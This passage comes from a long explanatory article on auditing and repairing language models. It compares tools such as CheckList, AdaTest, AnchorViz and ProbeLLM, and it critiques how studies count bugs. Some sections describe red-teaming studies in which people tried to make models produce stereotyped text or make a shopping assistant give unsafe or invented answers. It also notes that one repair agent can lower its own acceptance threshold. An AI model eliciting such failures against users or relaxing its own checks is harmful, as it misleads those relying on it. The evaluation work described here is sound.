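These closely resemble the examples that AdaTest's users had already worked on. CoDev's rule could mislead an auditor in the same way, and nobody has run a third tool on CoDev's finished concepts to look for remaining errors.

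A better time to stop is when a different kind of search also finds few errors. An auditor who has relied on generated examples could switch to real texts, ask a colleague to try, or use a different suggestion model. They should then label a random sample of new examples from the subgroup. If the model gets all 200 out of 200 right, the upper end of the Wilson interval for its error rate is below 2%.

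Adding more examples can also do harm. *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports that training two models on discovered failures helped up to about 150 to 200 examples, after which accuracy on similar failures fell slightly. It suggests this happens because repetitive failures teach the model narrow patterns. *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* (2025) also warns that training on every available example can add noise. The right number will differ between models, so an auditor should save the model after each round and be willing to return to an earlier version.

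### Fine-tuning newer models

Fine-tuning is still the default way to repair models that generate free text. According to *FORGE* (2026), developers who discover a defect after release can retrain from scratch, fine-tune broadly and risk disrupting correct behaviour, or leave the defect in place.

Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, automated most of the loop for small models that do one job. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, groups the logged failures and sets aside those that training can't fix, such as ambiguous inputs. It then writes new inputs to confirm that each weakness is real. The training data consist of:

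- corrected examples (40% to 60%)
- similar inputs with a different correct answer (25% to 35%)
- examples from the previous training set (10% to 20%).

The second group directly targets shortcuts like the one about immigration. Pioneer Agent also starts each round from the base model instead of the last repaired one. That makes it easier to undo a bad round, since nothing from the old dataset remains in the model.

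Pioneer Agent accepts a new model only if it scores at least 96% on the evaluation set, a threshold the agent can lower, and gets no more than two previously correct answers wrong on a regression set. The same regression limit applies to the previous round's evaluation set. In one test, a model that sorts requests into 30 categories went from 84.9% to 99.3% after the first repair. The second repair lowered the score to 98.5%, so Pioneer Agent went back to the model from the first repair.

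An auditor could borrow most of this, with two changes. First, the limit on broken answers should depend on the size of the regression set and the seriousness of the mistakes, since two broken answers are 4% of a set of 50 but 0.1% of a set of 2,000. Second, some of the logged failures should be kept out of training. The general design draws both the corrected training examples and the evaluation set from the same logged failures, so a high score may only show that the model has memorized them.

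Atreja and colleagues also compared Pioneer Agent with "naive" retraining on every logged example. On a trivia benchmark, naive retraining fell by only 0.9 points and finished 43 points behind Pioneer Agent. The abstract describes this gap as a decline, stating that naive retraining "degrades by up to 43 points". A more informative experiment gave every method correct labels for grade-school math problems. Naive retraining reached 64.4%, training only on clean problems 71.2%, and Pioneer Agent 72.2%. The difference between the last two is about six of 572 problems. Most of the benefit seems to have come from leaving out corrupted inputs, which an auditor can do by reading the examples before training.

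*RESCUE* (2026) repaired five failure patterns one after another, with mixed results. Qwen3-8B's average score on general benchmarks barely moved, from 66.63% to 66.25%, but the model lost four points on one benchmark and three on another, and gained two points on each of two more. Llama-3.1-8B gained three points on grade-school math and lost six on competition math. A developer who looked only at the average, or only at grade-school math, would have missed those losses.

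Retraining or editing a model hardly fixes some failures. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) tried to repair mistakes that models made when a problem's wording changed but its meaning didn't. Fine-tuning three layers of Llama-3 corrected 11.3% of them. A method that edits individual facts in a model's weights made Qwen slightly worse and left most edited cases with malformed outputs. These repairs were meant to test a theory about where errors arise, so a less restricted method might do better.

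A correct diagnosis can still suggest the wrong repair. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) found that OLMo2-1B, a small open model, succeeded on math problems 24% of the time when it used phrases such as "Let's recheck", compared with 44% otherwise. The repair trained the model on more text containing such phrases, rather than training it to avoid them. Afterwards it used them more often and succeeded more often when it did. The model's problem had been that it couldn't follow through after saying it would recheck.

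### Changing the instructions instead

Developers who can't or don't want to retrain a model often change its written instructions instead. This is much quicker, but it can break just as much.

In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer 180 reasoning questions using three lines of instructions. It got 143 right. The model was then given one of its failures, along with the correct answer, and rewrote its instructions. Of 27 rewrites, 14 fixed the question that had prompted them. But on average, a rewrite fixed about 10 of the 37 failures and broke about 44 correct answers, so accuracy fell by 19 points.

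More than half of the broken answers had format errors, such as running past the length limit or leaving out the final "Answer:" line. Many rewrites had removed or changed the line that controlled the format. In a second study, Rong He put that line where the model couldn't edit it. Rewrites then broke only 5% to 7% of correct answers on new questions, and accuracy fell by at most one point. The studies differed in other ways too, but protecting the output format is an easy precaution.

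The second study also suggests which failures are worth repairing. When the instructions contained a deliberately bad rule, to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, eight rounds of revision raised accuracy on new questions by 13 to 15 points. With sound instructions, eight rounds changed accuracy by less than one point. The bad rule caused many of the failures in the first case, while those in the second probably didn't share a single cause. The models were small, and stronger ones should write better instructions, but the result is still a good reason to confirm that a cluster has a common cause before writing a rule for it.

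Adding a rule for every cluster eventually backfires. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) checked 60 requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather, and found that performance could drop by 19% as they put more requirements into one prompt. Models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but after a model update, performance on these was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% as performance on stated requirements. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. An auditor should therefore keep testing for a behaviour even if the prompt doesn't need to mention it.

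Large companies make these mistakes too. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic tried to make Claude Code, its programming assistant, less wordy by adding an instruction that limited text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions, but broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality. The first tests missed the drop because they didn't cover what the change affected, so passing regression tests doesn't rule out problems they don't cover. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. It now requires every change to these instructions to pass a broad set of tests for each model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

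### A retraining checklist

1. Save the current model or instructions, along with their answers on the validation set and on the tests from every earlier repair.
2. Set aside fresh examples of the cluster for testing. Use real ones if possible, and never train on them.
3. Read the training examples once more. Remove doubtful labels and add similar inputs that need a different answer.
4. Decide how many correct answers you would give up for this repair, and which mistakes you would not accept at all.
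5. For fine-tuning, start with equal amounts of new and original data. For changed instructions, keep the output format out of the editable part.
6. Compare the old and new answers one by one. Count fixed and broken answers separately, and read the broken ones.
7. Search for new failures in the cluster and just outside it, especially among inputs with the opposite label.
8. Rerun the tests for all earlier repairs.
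9. If the losses exceed your limit, go back to the saved version and change the examples before trying again.
10. Stop when a different search method finds little and the model does well on a fresh random sample. Keep the tests for the next update.

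## How many bugs auditors find with different tools

If a sentiment classifier labels both "I didn't think the pizza was good" and "I didn't think the eggs were good" as positive, an auditor who saves both sentences has found two errors but probably only one bug. Whether a tool finds "five times as many bugs" therefore depends heavily on how the researchers count bugs.

### Rules for counting

In ordinary software, two crashes usually come from the same bug if one small correction stops both. A language model has no faulty line to correct, and retraining changes many answers at once, so researchers need another way to group errors. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) clusters the inputs that a model gets wrong and counts each cluster as one fault. This assumes that different clusters have different causes, which the paper acknowledges is only approximately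 true. The approximation is rough for text, because reviews that praise the past to complain about the present could easily be split into a cluster about clubs and another about hotels, even if the model gets them wrong for the same reason. People can instead sort the failures by hand, preferably without knowing which tool produced them.

Researchers also have to remove duplicates and invalid tests. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study of language models that look for security flaws in software, uses a strict procedure for this. Each model reviews its own reports and withdraws any that fail this review. The remaining reports are checked for duplicates, reviewed independently against the source code, and tested to confirm the flaw in practice. A model gets credit for each distinct flaw at most once per run. Strict filters can discard real findings. A check of 1,350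 withdrawn reports added 27 findings to the confirmed list.

How a study counts ambiguous cases can also change its result. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from groups that are often stereotyped tried to make a language model produce harmful text. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. A study that counted ambiguous cases differently for two tools could find a large difference where none existed.

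*VERA* (2026) compared a dashboard for assessing language models with a plainer baseline. Participants gave 60 answers in each condition and got 42 right with the dashboard and 27 with the baseline. The dashboard also led 36 to 22 under a stricter rule about which answers counted as confirmed.

Even a careful count doesn't show how many bugs people missed, because nobody knows how many a real model has. *RETAIN* (2024) avoided this problem by planting a known number of errors in model outputs. Twelve participants looked for them using a comparison tool and Excel, and had 15 minutes for each set. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

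### CheckList against working unaided

CheckList, the testing method from 2020, has two main parts. One is a list of capabilities to test, such as handling negation, typos or the order of events. The other is software that fills the gaps in a sentence template. It can turn "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" into "I didn't love the food" and every other combination of the words the user supplies.

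Ribeiro and colleagues tested the value of the capability descriptions and the template software with 18 people, who all had the equivalent of at least one graduate course in natural language processing. Each had two hours, including instructions, to test a model that decides whether two Quora questions are duplicates. Six worked unaided, six received short descriptions of the capabilities, and six received both the descriptions and the software.

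A test in this study is a group of inputs that check one behaviour, for example whether the model notices that "before" and "after" change a question's meaning. At the end, participants rated the failures on each test from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the failures weren't a bug, a 3 meant they were worth investigating and fixing, and a 5 meant no model with this bug should be in production. Tests rated 3 or higher counted as bugs. Total severity is the sum of all ratings of 2 or higher.

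| Average per person | Unaided | Capabilities only | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Inputs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Total severity | 10.8 | 21.7 | 23.7 |

People with both parts found 2.8 times as many bugs as people working unaided. Most of the gain came from the list of capabilities, which by itself raised the average from 2.2 bugs to 5.5. This page of suggestions was enough to fill the gaps left by the unaided group, who mostly tested typos, vocabulary and synonyms, and never tested things like negation or the order of events.

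The templates added only 0.7 bugs. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 2,700 inputs per person with templates and 51 with the list alone, so participants with templates tested about 50 times as many inputs and found 13% more bugs. Templates may still have helped some people a lot. Ribeiro's team noticed that participants without templates sometimes tested the right concept but missed the bug because their examples were too similar.

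Participants rated their own findings, which may have inflated the totals. Someone who has just read that negation is a basic capability may consider a failure on negation more serious. Ribeiro and colleagues had another person, who had written none of the tests, rate the bugs again, and the totals were nearly identical. One more person's opinion is limited evidence, but it makes it less likely that the threefold difference comes from generous ratings. A second rater can't fix the problem that two tests count as two bugs even if they expose the same flaw.

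Six people per group is also very few, given how much testers differ. In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation* (Bhatt, Jain and colleagues, 2021), five people followed the same written guidelines and each wrote 18 to 25 CheckList templates for the same detector of offensive content. The detector failed on 20% of the inputs from one person's templates and 38% of those from another's. Bhatt and colleagues also point out that a template can generate more examples and cover more capabilities but still reveal fewer bugs. With differences this large, one strong tester could easily account for the 0.7 bugs that the templates added, though the gap between 2.2 and 5.5 is harder to explain that way.

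Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier. The team thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to run about 20 with the researchers' help. They found many bugs they hadn't known about, even though they already tested the product extensively and customers had been reporting failures for years. Any five hours of concentrated testing might have revealed some of these bugs, so the session doesn't show how much CheckList itself contributed.

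### AdaTest against CheckList

AdaTest has a language model draft the tests, so the auditor mostly selects and sorts them. Ribeiro and Lundberg compared it with CheckList in a 2022 study of ten people who had a background in machine learning and language processing. Each did eight tasks of eight minutes, covering every combination of tool, model and topic. The two models were Microsoft's sentiment classifier and GPT-2, which was used to suggest the next word in a sentence. The order of the tools was random.

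Every task started with four tests that the model passed, and the goal was to find as many failures on the topic as possible. Ribeiro and Lundberg built a web interface for CheckList to match AdaTest's, so that differences in layout wouldn't affect the result. They also removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting.

Participants found about five times as many failing inputs per minute with AdaTest, and the advantage was similar on every topic. Ribeiro and Lundberg write that in "all 80 user+task scenarios" a person did worse with AdaTest only once, by a single test. But the ten participants each did eight tasks and used only one tool per task. Comparing the tools takes two tasks, so there were 40 comparisons rather than 80, though one loss in 40 is still very consistent.

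AdaTest seems to have helped because small changes in wording can matter in ways people wouldn't guess. The classifier correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral. It also labelled "I will not be coming back" correctly, but not when the writer added that they were sure they could find a better place. The classifier had failed only 4% and 0% of the tests that the CheckList researchers had published on the same topics.

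However, the comparison leaves out the most useful part of CheckList, its list of capabilities to test. In the 2020 study, nearly all the benefit came from giving people that list, but here the researchers had already chosen the topics. The templates were also at a disadvantage because they produce many similar sentences and the count excluded near-duplicates. Excluding them was right, because otherwise anyone could raise their score by adding a word to a template. But the result mainly shows that AdaTest's suggestions beat templates for finding varied failures within a given topic in eight minutes. A developer with a whole day and no given topic might do best by working through CheckList's list with AdaTest.

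### AdaTest against writing sentences by hand

The larger claim, a tenfold improvement, comes from Ribeiro and Lundberg's study of 24 non-technical Americans. The participants looked for harmless statements of left-wing and right-wing political opinion that the Perspective API, a commercial toxicity model, wrongly flagged.

For each topic, participants first spent five minutes with an interface modelled on Dynabench, a platform where people write examples to fool a model. They typed a sentence and watched the prediction change with every keystroke. They then spent ten minutes on the same topic with AdaTest and found, on average, about ten times as many failures per minute.

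Participants all used the plain interface first, so they had already spent five minutes learning what the classifier flagged when they opened AdaTest. That practice could explain part of the difference. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated its effect from the plain interface alone, where people found failures about 2.5 times as fast on their second topic as on their first. They call this a loose upper bound. Dividing the tenfold difference by 2.5 leaves AdaTest with a fourfold advantage.

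A fourfold advantage for AdaTest is probably too low an estimate. Participants had practised for 15 minutes before starting the second topic, including ten with AdaTest, so the 2.5-fold speedup reflects much more practice than five minutes of typing. The average for the plain interface also already includes the faster second session. For example, if people found 1 failure by hand on the first topic and 2.5 on the second, in the same amount of time, the average would be 1.75. Ten times that is 17.5, which is still seven times the practised rate of 2.5. The advantage would fall to four only if further practice made people another 1.75 times faster by hand.

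The bound is imperfect, though. It compares two different topics, so it misses what participants learned about a particular topic, such as which political words set off the classifier, and could use immediately in AdaTest. The short first session may also have made the plain interface look worse, because thinking of a first idea takes up a larger share of five minutes than of ten. But participants may also have used up their best ideas before they got to AdaTest.

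The advantage is very likely severalfold, but "tenfold" is too precise. Microsoft, where both researchers worked, describes the improvement as "up to" tenfold in its summary of the study. Alternating the order of the conditions would have largely solved the problem. Park and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of 71 auditors, 35 of whom started without AI help and 36 with it.

### Which failures other people confirm

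The six people who checked the statements in this study confirmed role-played statements about half as often as those from the participant's own political side. Twenty failures reported by someone playing a role may therefore yield about as many confirmed failures as ten from someone who holds the view. A company that ranked its testers by raw counts could reward those who understood the users least.

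The same problem could affect the comparison between tools. Ribeiro and Lundberg report the confirmation rates by political side, but not separately for AdaTest and the plain interface. People may be less careful about a sentence they accept with a click than about one they write themselves. To use invented percentages, if the judges confirmed 80% of the handwritten failures but only 40% of the accepted suggestions, a tenfold lead in raw failures would be a fivefold lead in valid ones. The real percentages could just as well favour AdaTest, but reporting them would have settled the question.

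### One person's results

Ribeiro and Lundberg also had one bilingual person with no technical background test two other commercial systems. The first translated English into Portuguese, and the tester looked for wrong or inconsistent genders, such as a female doctor who becomes male in translation. The second picked out names in text, and the tester looked for mistakes in what it labelled as a person. The tester spent 20 minutes on each task, divided between AdaTest and an interface like Dynabench.

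| Task | Bugs found by hand | Bugs found with AdaTest |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4 | 32 |
| Names of people | 0 | 16 |

"Bugs" again means failing inputs. The variety of the sentences is more informative than the totals. Working by hand, the person combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about relatives and jobs, such as "My mom is a doctor". With AdaTest, they found bugs involving 30 subjects and 27 predicates, including "The woman with the red dress is my best friend". So AdaTest helped this person move beyond their first idea, at least on translation.

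But one person's results are almost no evidence of how much other people would gain. Somebody who writes more imaginative sentences might have found ten bugs by hand, and somebody who dislikes sorting suggestions might have found fewer with AdaTest. The 48 bugs also aren't independent, because AdaTest uses each failure to look for similar ones. Whether some of them count as bugs depends on the definition of an error. For example, the system labelled Nathan as a person in a sentence about "Nathan the dog", which a developer might not bother to fix.

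Two teams tried AdaTest on their own products, and their results give some evidence that it also helps experienced testers. One team maintained a system that matches text to videos. One short session revealed new gender bias problems, even though outside testers had reviewed the system several times. The other team was building the model that recognises tasks in emails. In an hour, two members found many new bugs, including some they thought they had already fixed, such as flagging "John will wait for the decision" as a task. Neither team compared its results with those from another hour of its usual testing.

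### Why rates from different studies can't be ranked

Rastogi and colleagues report 0.83 failures per minute for AdaTest++, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList and 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest. The tools are hard to rank by these rates because, as Rastogi and colleagues warn, the earlier participants had an easier task, with a specific topic and some tests to start from.

A tool's ranking can change just because bugs are counted in different units. In Ribeiro and colleagues' 2020 study, people with both CheckList's list of capabilities and its templates found 6.2 bugs in two hours, or about 0.05 per minute. Rastogi and colleagues quote a rate four to ten times higher for the same tool. The rates differ because the lower one is based on whole tests with serious failures, while the higher one is based on single failing inputs.

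The target model matters just as much. An auditor who checks ten sentences a minute will find about three failures a minute if the model gets 30% of them wrong, but only one every two minutes if it gets 5% wrong. A tool tested on a weak model in 2020 could therefore find failures faster than a much more useful tool tested on a strong model today.

Ratios within one study are safer, because both groups test the same model under the same rules, but ratios from different studies shouldn't be multiplied together. CheckList users found 2.8 times as many bugs as unaided people, and AdaTest users found five times as many failures as CheckList users. This doesn't make AdaTest 14 times better than working unaided, because the first ratio is based on serious tests and comes mostly from CheckList's list of capabilities, while the second is based on failing inputs, on topics where the list didn't help.

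### When more failures mean fewer bugs

AdaTest is especially likely to find many examples of the same bug, because it builds each new prompt from the tests with the highest failure scores. This is useful for collecting training examples but can inflate a comparison. Here is an invented example in which two auditors test the same sentiment classifier for half an hour:

| Pattern of failure | Failing inputs, auditor A | Failing inputs, auditor B |
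|---|---|---|
| Praise with "didn't think" in front | 26 | 3 |
| Praise for how a place used to be | 4 | 3 |
| Neutral statements about immigration | 0 | 2 |
| Sarcastic thanks | 0 | 2 |
| Low expectations, pleasant surprise | 0 | 2 |
| **Failing inputs** | **30** | **12** |
| **Distinct bugs** | **2** | **5** |

Auditor A found two and a half times as many failing inputs as auditor B, but only 40% as many bugs. Removing near-duplicates would reduce A's count of failing inputs only if the filter treated sentences about pizza, eggs and a hotel pool as duplicates because they had the same problem.

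The number of bugs also depends on the rules for counting them. If the researchers require three failures before counting a pattern as a bug, B's total drops to two and the auditors tie. If they divide A's 26 sentences into food, hotels and films, A gains two bugs without finding anything new. Researchers should settle such rules before looking at the results, and report both counts.

A is not necessarily the worse auditor. If customers often write "didn't think" and rarely mention immigration, A may have found the bug that matters most, along with enough examples to start repairing it. Neither count measures how many users a bug affects. To estimate that, the auditor needs to know how common the pattern is in real texts.

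*Beyond Testers' Biases* (2023) introduced Weaver, a tool that uses a language model to suggest related concepts to test. Participants found about 11 failing tests each with or without Weaver, but with it they identified more concepts, spread over more clusters. Counting only failures would have missed this difference. Covering more concepts doesn't prove that participants found more distinct bugs, but 76% of them thought Weaver helped them find more diverse ones.

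The same problem arises in research on testing neural networks in general. *CAFD* (2026) calls it "highly misleading" to compare methods by their failure rates, since many inputs may fail for the same reason. It instead estimates the number of faults by clustering, which again raises the question of whether each cluster has a single cause.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have involved more people, but they have mostly studied other tasks. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), 276 participants looked for defects in video games across 800 test cases, with or without AI help and with or without detailed knowledge of the defects and the design documents. AI help significantly improved their performance, particularly when they had the detailed knowledge, but it made their decisions worse when the AI was wrong.

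The second finding is a good reason to check the validity of tests separately for each tool. An auditor who trusts a wrong suggestion records a bug that doesn't exist, and a raw count includes it as a success. The size of the improvement probably doesn't carry over to language models, because defects in a game are often visible on the screen, whereas an auditor of a language model may have to decide whether a sentence is sarcastic.

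*VERA*'s results show the risk of judging tools by questionnaires. Participants rated the ease of starting an evaluation on their own at 4.11 out of 5 on average. Of the nine who tried, only five succeeded at the first attempt, and two of the others gave up within seconds. CheckList's users gave similarly high ratings in 2020, including 4.5 out of 5 for whether the capabilities helped them test more thoroughly, but the number of capabilities they tested supports that rating.

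None of these newer studies repeats the comparison between AdaTest and CheckList. AdaTest used GPT-3 to suggest tests in 2022, and a current model would probably write better tests and follow instructions that GPT-3 couldn't. The target models have also improved, which leaves fewer easy failures to find, so the fivefold advantage could have grown or shrunk.

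## What people find compared with automated discovery

AdaTest's users found failures much faster than people working by hand, but a language model drafted most of their tests. A developer might reasonably wonder whether a program could do the whole job. Studies that seem to answer this make three different comparisons:

- a person against an algorithm that works alone
- people with machine help against people without it
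- the person's share of the failures against the machine's, within one session.

Neither the benefit people get from a machine's help nor the share of failures it drafts with them shows how many failures it would find alone. Someone may find three times as many failures with the machine's help and still find fewer than it would alone. Similarly, a machine that drafted 80% of the failures in a session might have drafted none of them without the person's ideas.

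In *AnchorViz*, Chen, Suh and colleagues (2018) compared people with algorithms. Park and colleagues compared the same people with and without AI help, and also counted shares within the assisted sessions. Rastogi and colleagues' failure counts for AdaTest++ are only shares.

### People against sampling algorithms

AnchorViz is a visual tool for finding errors in a text classifier. It shows web pages as dots inside a circle, coloured by the classifier's predictions. The user drags an example of a concept, such as a restaurant menu, to the rim, where it becomes an "anchor", and pages that share words with it move towards it. If the classifier is meant to find recipes, a dot near the menu anchor with the colour for "recipe" is worth opening because it may be a misclassified menu.

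Chen and colleagues tested the tool with 16 people from a large software company. Each had 20 minutes to find a varied set of pages that a cooking classifier had got wrong. The researchers had weakened the classifier by removing 25 of its 37 features, each a list of related words. The weakened classifier was wrong on 943 of 3,691 unlabelled pages, or 25.5%.

Participants found an average of 40.9 errors each, though this varied widely. The researchers then ran several algorithms on the same pages, including random sampling and uncertainty sampling, and took the first 50 pages each one selected. All but one participant had a higher share of errors among the pages they reported than any algorithm had among its 50.

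The kinds of error also differed. Some errors disappear when the misclassified page is added to the training data with its correct label. Others remain because the classifier lacks a feature that would let it learn from the page. Chen et al. call these feature blindness errors, and identified them by adding each page in turn and retraining the classifier.

| Pages | All errors | Feature blindness errors |
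|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| Selected by uncertainty sampling | 47.8% | 8.7% |

Uncertainty sampling found errors at nearly twice the normal rate, but it found feature blindness errors at about a third of the normal rate because it skips pages that the classifier gets confidently wrong. All but one participant found feature blindness errors at a higher rate than any algorithm did.

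However, the comparison favours the participants. They read pages and reported only those on which they disagreed with the classifier, while the algorithms' lists included every page the algorithms selected. Someone who read random pages and reported only the errors would also produce a list made up mostly of errors. A fairer measure in the same study covers all pages whose predicted label conflicted with the anchors around them, whether or not anyone had read them. For 12 of the 16 participants, more than 25.5% of these pages were errors, so the anchors themselves helped most people. But on average these pages included only about 13% of all the errors.

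The 16 participants also found many of the same pages. They averaged 40.9 errors each, or about 654 in total, but together reported only 493 different pages. They therefore missed at least 450 of the 943 errors in more than five hours of combined work.

Finding more errors didn't necessarily lead to a better classifier. When Chen and colleagues added the pages to the training data and restored the missing features, random pages improved test accuracy more than the pages found by 13 of the 16 participants. Random pages have roughly the same mix of subjects as the test pages, whereas people look for unusual ones. For example, someone exploring the collection could find recipes for insects, but the test set contained none. A developer who only wants higher overall accuracy could do well by labelling random pages, but the participants' work is more useful for learning what the classifier is missing.

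*AnchorViz* (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019), a longer article on the same tool, added an experiment in which people did the labelling in both conditions. Fourteen participants built classifiers from scratch for newsgroup messages about cars and about gun politics. Each had 20 minutes per topic, using AnchorViz for one and uncertainty sampling combined with keyword search for the other.

| Topic | Tool | Labels per person | Test accuracy |
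|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Uncertainty sampling and search | 36.3 | 79% |
| Cars | AnchorViz | 25.3 | 79% |
| Guns | Uncertainty sampling and search | 48.3 | 68% |
| Guns | AnchorViz | 27.0 | 69% |

AnchorViz users reached similar accuracy with fewer labels, but everyone had the same 20 minutes, so the tool didn't save time. On cars, each label took about 47 seconds with AnchorViz and 33 without it. The researchers didn't test for statistical significance because the sample was small and the two interfaces differed in several ways.

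Suh and colleagues also looked at where participants got their ideas for new features. Only one person thought of a concept from memory. The others got theirs from messages they were reading, as when the phrase "founding fathers" reminded someone of the second amendment. People seem to be much better at recognising gaps than at listing them in advance, so the examples a tool shows them matter a lot.

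### Who found the failures in AdaTest++?

AdaTest++ users found an average of 27.6 failures in the sentiment audits and wrote 5.6 of them themselves. In the question-answering audits, they found 19.6 and wrote 7.3. The suggestion model drafted the rest, about 80% of the failures for sentiment and a little over 60% for question answering.

These percentages show who wrote each sentence, not who had the idea. One participant saw a children's maths textbook nearby and started testing the system on simple arithmetic. If the suggestion model then wrote ten more arithmetic questions, all ten would count towards the machine's share. Participants also got ideas from the suggestions. One came across a question about the legal drinking age in Texas, which the system answered incorrectly. Rastogi and colleagues observed that participants testing the question-answering system relied mostly on their own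 experience at first and drew more on the suggestions as the session went on.

The topics may be better evidence of what people contribute. The six users created 27 topics of their own, and only two overlapped. Some of the failures they found involved Catholicism, abortion and gun control, which Rastogi et al. describe as under-reported in earlier research on bias. For example, the sentiment classifier labelled as negative a sentence about the Pope possibly lifting the ban on female priests, one about Democrats supporting gun control and abortion, and one about Republicans wanting tax cuts and opposing abortion.

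A program asked to list religions would presumably include Catholicism too, and might well suggest female priests. The study can't show whether it would, because people and the suggestion model always worked together. Each task also had only three users, so one person's interests could account for much of the list. Rastogi and colleagues call for further auditing of these failures.

### Students with and without AI help

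Park and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 71 students at a US university in February 2026. The students looked for failures in a simulated shopping assistant, such as unsafe recommendations or invented product details. They had 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. In the assisted part, one AI agent suggested messages to send, another, called the Detector, flagged possible failures in the assistant's replies, and a third drafted the report.

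The students' mean success rate rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. Pooling all the messages gives similar figures and allows a comparison by author:

| Messages | Sent | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written, without help | 248 | 11 | 4.4% |
| Self-written, with help available | 132 | 17 | 12.9% |
| Generated by the AI | 178 | 34 | 19.1% |

Of the 71 students, 30 did better with help, six did worse, and 35 had no successes with or without it. The students sent only about four messages in each part, so many of the 35 may have failed by chance rather than because the help was useless to them. If all the students had been equally able and succeeded at the pooled rates, about 28 would still have had no successes in either part.

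The generated messages succeeded somewhat more often than those that students wrote with help available, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study had no condition without a person. Students chose which suggestions to send, so the 19.1% success rate does not measure how well the machine would do alone.

More surprisingly, the students' own messages succeeded about three times as often when help was available. The students may have learned from the suggestions. One said that writing prompts became a lot easier "once I got the hang of it". But the students who learned this way may also have been the ones who kept writing their own messages, and the measure of success could explain part of the increase.

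### When the auditor also decides what counts

An attempt counted as successful if the student said so in the final report. In the assisted part, students decided this after seeing the Detector's assessment. The Detector flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, and the student's category for the failure matched the Detector's in 264 of those. Students submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged.

This kind of reliance could widen the gap between the two conditions. Students might accept the Detector's false alarms, which would make the assisted success rate too high, and overlook real failures without it, which would make the unaided rate too low. Suppose independent judges found that the unaided messages had succeeded 12.9% of the time, like the self-written messages in the assisted part. The unaided total would be 32 successes instead of 11, and the assisted rate of 16.5% would be only about 1.3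 times as high. That is an extreme case, but the study's results don't rule it out. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition they came from.

The students can't have accepted everything the Detector flagged, though. They counted only 51 of the 310 assisted exchanges as successes, so they must have rejected at least 224 of the flagged ones. It isn't clear how this fits with the near-perfect match on categories. Perhaps students kept the Detector's category but decided for themselves whether the attempt had worked. If so, the 96% match is weak evidence of how far they deferred on the main question.

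The other fields in the report deserve more suspicion. Students rated 43% of assisted exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of unaided ones, and their ratings matched the Detector's on 81% of flagged exchanges. The median report length also rose from 16 words to 52. A developer who reads a long report rated critical will probably assume that someone thought hard about it, but one student admitted spending little time thinking about the reports when working with the AI.

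The assistant, the Detector and the other agents all ran on the same version of Gemini, so if the assistant wrongly judged a reply to be reasonable, the Detector could easily make the same mistake.

### A search with no auditor

ProbeLLM searches for failures without a person. *ProbeLLM* describes the following procedure:

1. Take questions from an existing benchmark until the target model has got several wrong.
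2. Choose between a broad search, which looks for new subjects, and a local search, which makes small changes to an earlier question.
3. Choose an earlier question to build on, and have a language model write a new one. It can run Python code and search the web to work out the correct answer.
4. Have a judging model compare the target model's answer with the correct one, and record the result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then group the failures and describe each group.

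The choice in step 3 has to balance questions that have already led to many failures against those that ProbeLLM has hardly tried. It picks the question $v$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(v) = \hat{p}(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

$\hat{p}(v)$ is the share of tests built on $v$ that the target model failed, $N(v)$ is the number of those tests, and $N(u)$ is the number built on $v$'s parent, the question $v$ came from. The constant $\beta$ sets how much ProbeLLM favours unexplored questions. Suppose two questions share a parent with 12 tests, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If the target model failed six of ten tests built on the first question and one of two built on the second, their scores are about 0.85 and 1.06. ProbeLLM would pick the second question, although its failure rate is lower, because two tests are too few to judge it by.

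To group the failures, ProbeLLM first has a language model describe what went wrong in each answer. It then clusters the failures using both the question and this description. The clustering algorithm leaves out any failure that doesn't clearly belong to a group.

A language model names each group of failures after receiving a few typical ones and some from the edge of the group. For each failure at the edge, it also receives the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. These correct answers help show where the weakness ends, but they don't replace an error rate measured on fresh examples, because the search chose which questions to ask.

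### How good are ProbeLLM's findings?

The failures ProbeLLM found in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, formed 19 clusters of about 13 each. Failures from existing benchmarks formed four clusters of about 60. *ProbeLLM* interprets the larger number of clusters as finer and more varied coverage. That may be right, but the local search produces many variations of one question, and a clustering algorithm could easily put each family of variations in its own small cluster. Both sources contributed about 240 clustered failures, so the higher cluster count may partly reflect families of questions instead of different causes of failure.

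Between 32% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 51% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of failures also didn't fit any cluster. An auditor who read only the named clusters would miss these failures.

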